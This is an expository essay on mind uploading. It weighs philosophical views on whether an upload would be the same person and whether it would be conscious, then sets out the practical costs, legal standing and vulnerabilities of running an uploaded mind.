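Philosophers who think people are organisms reject uploading as a route to immortality. Eric Olson argues that each of us is a human animal, and that a program can't be the continuation of an animal. The usual reply is that if surgeons moved someone's brain into another body, most of us would say the person had gone with the brain and left the animal behind. Olson answers that this shows whom we would care about afterward, but doesn't settle whether that person is the original one. His answer concedes a good deal to Parfit's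 view that identity isn't what matters in survival, because someone deciding whether to buy an upload is mostly asking what to care about.

Chalmers thinks gradual uploading is the form most likely to preserve identity. He imagines doctors replacing 1 percent of a person's brain each month with parts that do the same job, so that the brain is fully artificial after 100 months. The person doesn't seem to die in any one month. If the person after each month is the same person as the month before, then the person at the end is the original. He then extends the argument to faster uploads. If a person survives replacement over 100 months, they should also survive it over 100 days, and even over 100 seconds, which is close to an ordinary destructive upload.

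The weakness of Chalmers's argument is that small steps can add up to a large change. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing all of them does. His argument is better than the heap argument in one respect, because the person's thinking stays the same throughout, whereas the heap gets smaller. The practical difficulty is greater, since replacing 86 billion neurons over ten years would mean replacing about 270 every second, each with a device matched to a living cell that nobody can yet measure in place.

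Michael Cerullo, in a 2015 paper on uploading and branching identity, proposes that one person's consciousness can continue in several successors, which Parfit's argument rules out. After a harmless scan, Anna would continue both as the woman and as the upload. Each would be the same person as the original Anna, but they would not be the same person as each other. Critics object that this breaks the logic of identity. Cerullo's defenders can say that being the same person over time was never strict identity, just as both branches of a forked road continue the road that led to the fork. But the theory gives less comfort than it seems to, because the woman by the scanner will still die, and the upload keeps nothing that she experiences after the scan.

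| View | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the person alive | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson: a person is an animal | Death | The upload is someone new | Death at some stage |
| Parfit: continuity is what matters | About as good as survival | Both have what matters | About as good as survival |
| Chalmers: gradual change is safest | Uncertain | Probably someone new | Probably survival |
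| Cerullo: persons can branch | Survival | The person continues as both | Survival |

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 54 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation is death, while about 27 percent favored survival. No experiment could settle the question, because the upload would wake up and report that the procedure had worked whether or not the original person had survived. Kurzweil concedes that whether a restored mind file is really the person is a question for philosophy.

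### Whether the upload would be conscious

The question of whose experiences an upload has arises only if it has any. Most uploading advocates hold functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. Pain, for example, is the state that damage causes and that leads to distress and avoidance. On this view the material doesn't matter, so an emulation that reproduces the cause-and-effect relations inside the brain also has its mind.

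John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. His answers are perfect, but he understands none of them. Functionalists replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

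Another reply to Searle supposed that the program emulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagined the man operating water pipes with a valve for each synapse, and said there was still no understanding anywhere. He thought minds depend on the brain's biological powers, as digestion depends on the stomach. Just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet, he argued, simulating a brain would not be enough to produce a mind.

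The storm comparison is weaker than it looks. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator really adds, because adding is a matter of how information changes. Searle assumes that consciousness is like wetness, while functionalists assume that it is like adding. The pipe example also relies on our not seeing where experience would be, but we can't see that by looking at neurons either.

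Chalmers argues for the functionalist side by imagining a woman whose neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so her behavior never changes. If the final machine has no experiences, then hers either vanished at one particular neuron, which seems arbitrary, or faded slowly while she went on sincerely reporting bright colors. In the second case, she would be reasoning normally yet badly wrong about her own mind. Chalmers finds it more plausible that her experience doesn't change. His argument doesn't rule out fading, and it covers only copies that preserve every neuron's responses. The spiking networks that now run at human scale are nowhere near that detailed.

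Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, instead identifies consciousness with Φ (phi), a measure of how much the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Neurons in the brain act on each other in dense loops, but each transistor in an ordinary processor affects only a few others at any moment, so the processor's Φ is tiny whatever program it runs. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch conclude that a perfect brain emulation on such a computer would behave like the person but experience nothing. Under the theory, neuromorphic chips could in principle be conscious, because their artificial neurons physically act on one another.

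The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that, under the theory, a simple grid of logic gates doing almost nothing could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which many readers counted against the theory. Researchers pointed out in 2019 that any network with loops can be unrolled into one without loops that gives the same outputs but has no Φ. Because every experiment on consciousness relies on what people do or report, no experiment could show which of the two networks was conscious. Defenders reply that a theory can be tested on human brains, where reports are reliable, and then applied elsewhere.

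An upload's own testimony wouldn't show whether it is conscious, because a good emulation of someone who says "I am conscious" will say so either way. People choosing an upload could hedge by paying for hardware that satisfies both theories, but today's neuromorphic chips use simplified neurons, so these people would give up some accuracy in the copy for a better chance that it is conscious.

### What "immortal" would mean

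Suppose that the upload is conscious and is the person. It wouldn't age, but it could still end.

Backups protect an upload against some losses. If three copies in different places each have a 1 percent chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the accidents are unrelated, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. Kurzweil suggests that by the 2040s it may be close to impossible to destroy every copy of oneself. But a backup restores the person only as they were on the day of the copy, so an upload that backs up once a year could lose up to a year of memories. On a strict view of identity, the running version has died and the restored backup is an earlier version that takes its place.

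If all three copies depend on one company, an upload is more likely to be lost through a change in that company than through an accident. About half of publicly traded American companies disappear within about ten years, most through mergers, so an upload might change hands ten times in a century. If each transfer has a 95 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60 percent.

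An upload also has to pay for electricity. The table gives the yearly cost of running one in real time, starting from the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin chips and a price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and assuming that efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years.

| Model | 2026 | 2050 | 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network (10^18 FLOP/s) | $380,000 | $800 | $1 |
| Ion channels and voltages (10^22 FLOP/s) | $3.8 billion | $8 million | $13,000 |

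Hardware adds to the cost. On the 2.5-year trend in speed per dollar, a $1 million machine in 2075 could run two of the more detailed models, so each would need about $500,000 of equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, that comes to $100,000 a year. A fund earning 3 percent after inflation would need about $3.8 million to pay both bills indefinitely, or less if costs kept falling. An upload with less money could run more slowly. At a tenth of normal speed, it would need roughly a tenth of the computing but would experience only ten years per century.

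Kurzweil expects falling prices to make uploading widely available, as they did for mobile phones, which were once a luxury and now number in the billions. The comparison suits the cost of running a brain model better than the cost of making one. Manufacturers can make the same phone for every customer, but each person's brain needs its own scan, which involves a great deal of physical work.

An upload would also lack clear legal standing. Nectome's procedure starts after the client is legally dead, so the client's property passes to heirs, and the upload would own nothing unless a trust held money for it. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026) reproduces a New Scientist article in which Borys Wróbel of Nectome says that clients would have to donate their brains and bodies for scientific research. The law would then treat the preserved client as a research donation. According to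 Hoodline, the preservation researcher Brian Wowk argues that declaring death when blood flow stops is a practical convention, not a biological boundary, but courts and insurers follow that convention. No court has recognized a computer program as a person with a right to life, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, which might also cover an emulation. Unless the law changed, switching off an upload would probably be treated as deleting a file.

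The operator of the machine could pause the upload, slow it down, edit it, or copy it and put the copies to work. The upload couldn't move elsewhere without the operator's help, and might not be able to tell if it had been edited. Kurzweil considers one part of the problem, the right to delete oneself. If deletion is easy, someone could trick or force an upload into it, but if it is hard, an upload in misery might be unable to escape. He trusts engineers to find safeguards comparable to those that have protected nuclear weapons.

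Before the procedure, Nectome staff interview each client about what should happen if the company is about to lose control of the body, for example because of a change of government. One option is to keep the body preserved under someone else's control. Another is cremation, for clients who would rather not be revived at all than be revived by the wrong people.
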